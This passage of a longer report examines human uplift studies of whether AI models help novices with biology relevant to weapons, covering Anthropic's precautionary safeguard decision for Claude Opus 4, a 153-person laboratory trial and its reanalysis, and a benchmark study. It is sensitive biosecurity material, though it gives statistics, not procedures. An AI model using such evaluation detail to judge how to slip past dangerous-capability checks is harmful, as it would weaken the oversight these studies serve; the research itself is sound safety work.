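Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their small sample, but they also argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because participants differ so much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is so hard to measure. They recommend studying how uplift happens by dividing a procedure into segments, letting everyone attempt each segment even after failing an earlier one, and recording the number and type of mistakes.

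In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, most first-attempt failures came on the second day. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. The commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) also treats these observations as more valuable than the success rates.

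Five people are enough to discover a problem but not to show how common it is. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this limit partly because they think regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that requires a single answer. But Anthropic had faced a similar decision seven months earlier, when it had to choose a set of safeguards before releasing Claude Opus 4.

They offer a rule of thumb for sample size, which is to make the AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time will make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% success rate would matter. The rule gives a group of 100, which is still too small to be reassuring, because it has a 37% chance of containing no successes when the true success rate is 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people.

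### Why Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. It required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the requirement also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

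Under this clause of Anthropic's policy, an inconclusive result from a small trial could keep the restrictions in place, whereas a rule that required safeguards only after danger was proven would leave the model unrestricted. A developer that wanted fewer safeguards would then have a reason to run a larger trial, the reverse of the usual incentive.

The planning trial was one of several tests. In two long virology tasks, Anthropic had models work alone as agents. It treated scores below 50% as ruling out dangerous capability, scores above 80% as indicating it, and scores in between as a reason for further evaluation.

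| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times control acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% or above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task, success within five attempts | Below 50% or above 80% | 72% | 64% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 scored above the upper limit on one virology task and in the middle on the other. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons pathway. But Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons questions, and both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

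Sonnet 4 fell in the middle range on both virology tasks, so these results did not rule out dangerous capability by themselves. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 based on the whole set of tests, including Deloitte's finding that the model performed similarly to its predecessor. This decision may well have been right, but it required judgment because the limits alone did not determine it.

Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It called the measure precautionary and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model to be below the threshold. Besides filters, the protections included monitoring for attempts to evade them and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had started preparing them before Opus 4, in anticipation of more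 capable models, so much of the work was already done.

Perrigo called the decision the policy's "first real test" in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Epoch AI reviewed the published tests and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

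### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Epoch AI's two conclusions are consistent if the standard for adding safeguards is expected harm. Let p be the probability that the model gives serious uplift, H the harm to be expected if it does and has no extra safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. H already allows for the chance that nobody attempts an attack. If the safeguards prevent all the added harm, a developer should apply them when

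p × H > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C/H. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million, counting both the developer's spending and the losses to legitimate users, and the expected harm is $2 billion. Acting is then worthwhile at any probability above 1%. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the figure rises to 2%. Both are far below the level of certainty at which a researcher would normally announce a discovery.

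A small trial is useful under this rule only if it could move p across the threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model raises success from 20% to 50%, and a 90% chance that it has no effect. A null result with ten people per group would lower that 10% only to about 8%, while a significant result would raise it to about 65%. A trial of this size might therefore give the developer good reason for alarm, but could provide little reassurance.

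Waiting for a better trial also has a drawback, because a developer that insists on one will often get the results only after releasing the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a laboratory study takes weeks to months, and conclude that repeating one for every new model is not viable. Filters on a hosted model are easier to reverse, since the developer can relax them once it knows more.

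The rule is weak because nobody knows H, and a large enough guess will justify almost any restriction at almost any probability. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and says its staff disagree about the size of the risk and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. The rule makes this disagreement easier to see, but the company still has to choose the numbers.

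### The objections

Precautions can hinder legitimate researchers. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of its newer models by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut of that size implies that the company had come to see most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary. It also shows that a developer can reduce the burden on researchers without abandoning the safeguards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic maintained that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and said that beneficial and harmful requests are often hard to tell apart.

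Another complaint is that Anthropic chose the scenario, the limits and the wording of the conclusion while having a commercial interest in the result. A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was unsure how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. The distinction made no difference to the safeguards on Opus 4, but it matters for accountability, because a company that never says a model has crossed a threshold is harder to hold to its predictions.

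Gupta and colleagues at Amazon propose fixing the criteria before a trial begins, including who counts as a non-expert and what size of effect is material. They describe Anthropic's assessments as qualitative, with no control groups or predefined statistical thresholds, which is too harsh on the Opus 4 trial because it had a control group and numerical limits. However, Anthropic had no stated rule for handling uncertainty around those limits. It could have required the upper confidence limit to fall below 2.8 before clearing a model. Under that rule, Sonnet 4 might have failed, depending on what the ± figures mean.

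Developers can also change their thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic's next level up, ASL-4, concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. The corresponding threshold in 2026 is whether a model can replace scarce world-leading specialists. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of a 2026 system card, the policy that Anthropic adopted that February also puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Some revision is sensible, because developers wrote the early thresholds before they knew how models would behave or which tests would remain useful. But it is harder for outsiders to check a decision against a number set in advance when the decision depends more on overall judgment.

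### How developers justify biological risk levels now

OpenAI soon adopted similar reasoning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company treated the product, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same decision for the model released in August. Neither decision required a clear positive result from a human uplift trial. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 lists tests of virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols and tacit knowledge among its biological evaluations.

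Human trials were already unusual by then. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its 100-person study in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations in mid-2025, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

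Anthropic continued to run trials for a time. A later system card lists an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial", and the outside summary *CB Threat Models* describes another for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. By September 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it might omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

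This makes some sense. Anthropic now "conservatively" treats its strongest models as having passed the first biological and chemical threshold, now called CB-1, which concerns help to people with basic training. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has. Since the safeguards are already in place, measuring help to novices more precisely would change little. The open question is whether a model has reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and world-leading expertise.

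Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and a small sample is much weaker support for a negative conclusion than for a positive one. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two judged it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but none of the human-run results in the card compares people using the model with people working without AI.

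Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Even if both specialist teams had outscored all three generalist teams, there would have been a one-in-ten probability of that happening by chance. The failure to find a difference is worrying here because it may mean that the model closed most of the gap in expertise. Seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model, although no team tried to do so.

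Anthropic's confidence about CB-2 had already fallen. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, the company called its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted access to some dual-use biology for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so a mistake about the threshold would do less damage. It kept a similar division for the next release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, offered to everyone as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos.

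An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. Its main criticism is that the finding rests on the subjective ratings of possibly fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test gave the model too little computing time compared with the human participants. They recommend recruiting more experts and letting an independent assessor examine the unpublished data. Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy, but it disclosed no equivalent check for chemical and biological weapons.

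## The Active Site laboratory trial with 153 novices

The laboratory pilots at Anthropic and Los Alamos had eight and ten participants. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a trial of the same kind with 153 people over eight weeks. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the trial was the largest public one of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. The main outcome was achieved by 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of people without it, which was not a significant difference. But those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial is far less precise than its size suggests.

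### Eight weeks without an instructor

Active Site recruited participants from the Boston area. Four in five were undergraduates, half studied a biological science, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They fit OpenAI's definition of a novice fairly well.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, so the participants count as separate observations, unlike the members of RAND's teams.

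The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus are the core steps in making a virus from a genetic sequence, and the main outcome was completing all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

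People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, the model used in Anthropic's planning trial, and Active Site added new models as the companies released them. Because participants could switch between models, the trial measured the effect of access to the leading models of mid-2025 as a group and could not show whether any one of them was safe to release.

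All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before random assignment. Active Site then blocked AI tools on the internet-only group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. In exit surveys, four of the group's 76 members said they had occasionally used AI to study, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together before testing.

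The researchers registered the main outcome and a one-sided test before participants started work, and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Before seeing the results by group, they lowered the standard for virus production to what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied, and replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are few. They therefore could not have chosen these changes to favour a particular result.

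### Nine successes

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.29 |

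The 95% confidence interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

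The successes were also concentrated in a few people. In the internet-only group, 14 people succeeded at DNA assembly and nine at virus production. Five people succeeded at both, compared with the two or so expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on a few unusually able or persistent people and on which group they were randomly assigned to.

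Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025).

There is reason for some caution about that second figure. Dropping people because of what they did after random assignment can make the groups unequal, although the losses here were almost identical (12 people and 13). A larger problem is that Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. AI probably did help with cell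 culture, but this trial alone doesn't firmly establish that.

### Progress short of completion

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by recording how far everyone got. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of DNA assembly.

The 22 results are far from independent, because the same people attempted all four tasks and anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four. An early lead, such as more people in the AI group starting a task, carries through to later steps even if AI gave no further help. If the results were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of at least 21 favouring AI would be about 1 in 180,000, but that figure does not apply to results this closely linked.

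To deal with this, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the furthest step each person reached. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. These figures correspond very roughly to one-sided p-values of 0.19 to 0.04. They support a modest benefit, but much less strongly than the count of 21 out of 22.

The researchers had also preregistered one partial goal, or milestone, for each task. More people in the AI group reached the milestone in three of the four tasks. The gap was largest in percentage points for cell culture (75% against 65%) and largest as a ratio for measuring RNA (18% against 9%). None of these differences was statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues noted that the milestones came late in each task and so did not capture much of the early progress.

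The significance of the extra progress is less clear. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, in which case the steps are evidence of real uplift that the main outcome did not capture. But people can also act sooner without getting closer to finishing. In DNA assembly, the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no quicker to request the right materials.

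Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a range of probable effects. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so each task's result informs the estimates for the others. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

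The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical single task happens to match the one for the main outcome, finishing all three core tasks. The two limits are not equivalent, because gains at each stage multiply. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three.

The pooled estimate has other weaknesses. The researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished, and it combines hard tasks with easy ones, for which the ratio cannot be large. When 78% of people can already measure liquids accurately, even perfect performance with AI would be an improvement of only 1.29 times. The estimate is still the best single summary of the trial because it uses all the results instead of nine successes. It suggests a modest average benefit but does not rule out a slight handicap or a doubling of performance.

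### Why 153 people were too few

Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and they wanted 90% power instead of the usual 80%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard approximation gives 72 people per group. They used a close variant and settled on about 75.

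*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that shows how uncertain those assumptions were. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the trial's outcome before the results were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. These forecasts could not have influenced the trial's design, because Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was almost over.

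The table shows how many people the trial would have needed for 90% power under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People per group (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 280 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 385 |
| Observed base rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |

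Every set of forecasts implied a larger trial than the one Active Site ran. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and their forecasts imply a sample nearly four times the planners' figure. The virologists expected much higher success rates in both groups. Even if they had been right, the trial would have been far too small, because a ten-point difference is hard to detect when success is common.

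The planners accurately predicted the internet-only group's success rate at cell culture (53% expected, 55% observed) but overestimated it for DNA assembly (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed). Requiring people to complete several tasks makes such errors worse, because the success rates multiply. If success at each task were independent, the planners' three figures would imply that 13% of people would complete all of them. The planners arrived at 18.8% because they assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production.

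Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was underpowered. They calculate that, given the observed base rate, it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so these ratios correspond to AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% and 17%, respectively.

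Whether the trial was too small, however, depends on which kind of effect matters. The planners wanted to detect an absolute rise of 21.6 percentage points. From a base of 6.6%, that would be a rise to about 28%, and the trial had more than the roughly 50 people per group needed to detect it. But it was too small to detect the *relative* effect they had planned for, a little more than a doubling, which would have needed about 270 people per group. The low base rate therefore made the trial more informative than planned for a regulator worried about the number of extra people who could build a virus, but much less informative for one worried about how far AI multiplies an existing risk.

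Hong and colleagues recommend either a larger pilot, which might have revealed the low base rate in time, or a longer trial, in which more people would have time to finish. Researchers could also fix the number of successes they need in advance and recruit until they reach it, as some medical trials do. The result would then be precise even if they guessed the base rate wrong, but the length and cost of the trial would be uncertain, and Active Site's trial had already cost $1.9 million.

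### What the upper limit excludes

The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. That excludes the 21.6-point rise the planners assumed and the 15-point rise in the median forecasts. But the planners and forecasters also expected AI to make success a little over twice as likely, and the interval for the ratio does not exclude that, because it extends to 2.62.

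The two intervals are consistent. If the true success rates were 4% without AI and 10% with it, the difference of six percentage points and the ratio of 2.5 would both lie inside their intervals. In that case, the internet-only group did slightly better than its true rate by chance, and the AI group did worse. The trial therefore supports a clear statement about absolute uplift and a much weaker one about relative uplift.

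Active Site designed the trial to test for superiority, which means that it started from the assumption that AI does not help and looked for evidence that it does. For a developer that wants to show a model is safe, the starting assumption should be the opposite. If p1 is the success rate without AI, p2 is the rate with it and Δ (delta) is the largest increase anyone is willing to tolerate, the two kinds of trial try to reject different hypotheses:

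superiority trial: reject p2 − p1 ≤ 0

upper-bound trial: reject p2 − p1 ≥ Δ

Medical researchers use the second design, which they call a non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a stated margin. In a misuse evaluation, participants' success is the harm, so researchers would try to show that the AI group does not outperform the control group by more than the margin. When a small trial produces no significant result, its starting assumption stands. That assumption is that the model adds no risk in a superiority trial and too much risk in an upper-bound trial, so a developer gains nothing from running an upper-bound trial with too few participants.

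If AI truly makes no difference and the success rate is p in both groups, the number of people needed per group is approximately:

n = (z_alpha + z_beta)^2 × 2p(1−p) / Δ^2

The table uses the trial's base rate of 6.6% and a one-sided 95% limit.

| Largest tolerable rise | Per group, 80% power | Per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 106 |
| 5 points | 305 | 420 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 2,640 |

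The trial happened to be just large enough to have an 80% chance of excluding a ten-point rise. The one-sided upper limit from its results is about 5.4 points. If Active Site had set a margin of ten points in advance, it could have reported that AI's uplift on this outcome was below that margin. With a margin of five points, it would have narrowly failed to show this. Ruling out a doubling, measured as a ratio, with 80% power would take roughly 360 people per group. Because nobody set a margin, readers have to decide whether 5.4 points is reassuring, and they can choose a margin that suits them.

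An upper-bound trial also must be run more carefully. Many faults make the two groups look alike, such as people dropping out, members of the control group using AI, or members of the AI group hardly using it. These faults make it harder to claim an effect in a superiority trial, so researchers usually treat the resulting bias as conservative, but in an upper-bound trial they make it easier to declare a model safe.

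Active Site's main analysis included the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and counted those who had not finished as failures. When only people who attended regularly are included, the upper end of the two-sided interval rises from 6.9 to 8.2 points, partly because the sample is smaller. The difference is modest here, but a developer relying on such a trial should have to meet its margin in both analyses.

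Light use of AI is a more serious concern. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some participants barely used the models and 40% never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph can help it diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. This is some evidence that participants would not have done much better by using AI more. It doesn't show what people skilled at using AI could have achieved, and a determined attacker would have a strong reason to become skilled.

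Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, says that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect" and that only a larger sample could measure the effect precisely. This is fair if "large" means an absolute rise of at least ten points. Hong and colleagues go a little further, saying that their pooled estimate excludes effects above 2.6 times. That limit comes from the later analysis and applies to a typical task, not to building a virus from start to finish.

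Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small adjustment seems right because the result was imprecise and concerned only part of what an attacker would have to do.

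The trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, planning an attack or releasing a pathogen. Active Site simplified some of the tasks and presented all three separately, so participants who completed them all had not carried out one continuous project. The harmless virus they made is generally considered easier to produce than influenza.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Models had already outperformed virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, so the trial's result needed an explanation. The models may have given good advice, but novices lacked the manual skill (a form of tacit knowledge) to carry it out. Alternatively, the advice may have been wrong. Which explanation is right matters because developers can quickly improve a model's advice but not its users' manual skill.

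Hong and colleagues reported that the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials for DNA assembly, and that novices might not recognise a bad answer. They also suggested that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

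Some readers put more weight on manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary published the following month, compared the trial with a study in which AI had greatly helped novices with written biology problems. It concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones.

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND published a reanalysis that weakens this conclusion. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on how participants chose which of the supplied materials to combine, a step in DNA assembly that people do at a computer. It requires no manual skill, and a good model should be able to help with it.

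Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task, so 44 appeared to have chosen the correct materials and then failed in the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong combination, and another four had used the right combination but the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

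| People in the AI group who | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices at this step | 56 | 29 |
| Completed DNA assembly | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the right choices | 21% | 41% |

The number of people who failed after making workable choices falls from 44 to 17. Nearly two-thirds of the 48 who requested materials but did not complete the task were attempting something that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

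The 41% is an upper estimate of how often the whole group would have succeeded at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as one. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and some of those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. The figure is also based on only 29 people, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%. Even the lower bound is above the 21% implied by the original coding.

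Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the models. They found that mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and handled poorly written questions badly, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. This fits the original result for DNA assembly, the only task in which the AI group had a lower success rate than the internet-only group. But that gap was just two people and could easily be chance. The recoded figures also cover only people with AI, so they can't be used to tell whether the models' advice was worse than what people found by searching.

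The reanalysis does not change the trial's main result, because the number of people who completed the core tasks (four with AI and five without) does not depend on how the intermediate steps are coded. It does change the explanation for that result, and it shows a danger in relying on intermediate steps. Each step requires its own definition of success, and a generous definition can make a problem caused by poor advice look like one caused by poor manual skill. For example, one of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues counted was requesting the correct materials, and a person could pass it by requesting the right materials along with several wrong ones.

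SecureBio had already argued that the need for basic laboratory skill offers little protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say people can learn routine techniques within weeks but need years to develop the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

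The trial offers some support for their view of routine skills, because more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow human cells. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, though it was close to their own planning figure. But only 12% of the same group produced a virus. Bad choices made before the bench work may also have caused some of those failures, and the reanalysis of DNA assembly cannot show how many.

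Hong and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis, but much of it is compatible with what they wrote. They had warned that their results might not represent the worst case, and that newer models specialised for biology made fewer errors in this kind of work. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote about such trials before the reanalysis for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He argued that they might underestimate a model's real-world capabilities because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. He still thought the trial was evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

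Righetti's conclusion about mid-2025 still holds after the reanalysis, because bad advice limits what an attacker can do just as clumsy technique does. That limit lasts only as long as the advice stays bad, so the result is a poorer guide to later models than it would be if manual skill had been the main obstacle. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial, and Righetti has proposed running such trials every six months.

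If the forecasters are right, a repeat of the trial would need to be much larger. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet-only group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per group to detect an 11% rate in the AI group with 90% power. The forecasters gave these estimates before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how many failures had begun with a wrong choice at the computer.

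## The Scale AI and SecureBio study on eight biology benchmarks

Eight days after Active Site published its laboratory trial, another study of novices appeared to find the opposite. It came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on hard biology problems than novices with only the internet. The participants worked entirely on computers ("in silico"), with many of the same mid-2025 models that Active Site had used.

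### Ten people with many questions, 47 with one task

The study had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people from fields such as English, psychology and film spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each.

Zhang and colleagues took the problems from eight benchmarks covering subjects such as virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens and the control of simulated laboratory equipment. Participants had an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a multi-part virology design problem. Those with AI could use several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers.

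Novices with AI outscored internet-only novices on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores, along with comparisons against experts and models working alone.

| Comparison group | Benchmark | Novices with AI | Comparison group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 5% |
| Novices with internet only | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 10% |
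| Experts with internet only | Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% |
| Experts with internet only | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 31% |
| Experts with internet only | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 33% |
| Models alone | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| Models alone | LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Best model alone | Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% |

The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, although the abstract presents it as a ratio of accuracies. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so people with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many right answers. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27% if accuracy without it is 5%. The effect is large anywhere in that range, but even with AI the novices got most of the questions wrong.

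The novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on the multiple-choice tests, so the extra time may explain some of their advantage.

### Ten people and 400 answers

The ten-person cohort worked through 206 questions, and two people answered most of them, which makes roughly 400 answers. An able person tends to do well on many questions, so a second answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from somebody new. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person gives m answers, then in a study that compares one group of people with another:

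design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = total number of answers / design effect

Suppose ten people give 40 answers each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 400 answers carry as much information as about 45 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be. Recruiting ten more people would double the effective number of answers. Asking the original ten twice as many questions would raise it only from 45 to 48, and no number of questions could raise it past 50.

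RAND's three-person teams are the extreme case. Each team's members shared one score, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 3. *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education* (2026) applies the same correction, with a ρ of 0.10, to a pilot that assigns whole class sections to different ways of using AI.

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this loss by comparing each of the ten participants' results with and without AI. Participants alternated, using AI for one task and only the internet for the next. A strong participant raises both averages, so differences in general ability cancel out. If AI helps everyone equally, the design effect becomes 1 − ρ, and 400 answers give as much information as about 500 independent ones.

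But some people gain more from AI than others. If the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average gain measured from ten people has a standard error of about 3 points, however many questions they answer. Adding questions also cannot make up for the narrow range of people in the sample.

The statistical models in the study's appendix include a separate baseline for each participant, a separate difficulty for each question and, where possible, a separate gain from AI for each participant. When a model with separate gains would not fit the data, the researchers refitted it without them, which assumes that everyone benefits equally and can make the interval too narrow. The main conclusion would hold even if the true standard error were twice as large. The interval for the odds ratio would then run from about 1.6 to 11, which still excludes 1, the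 value for no effect.

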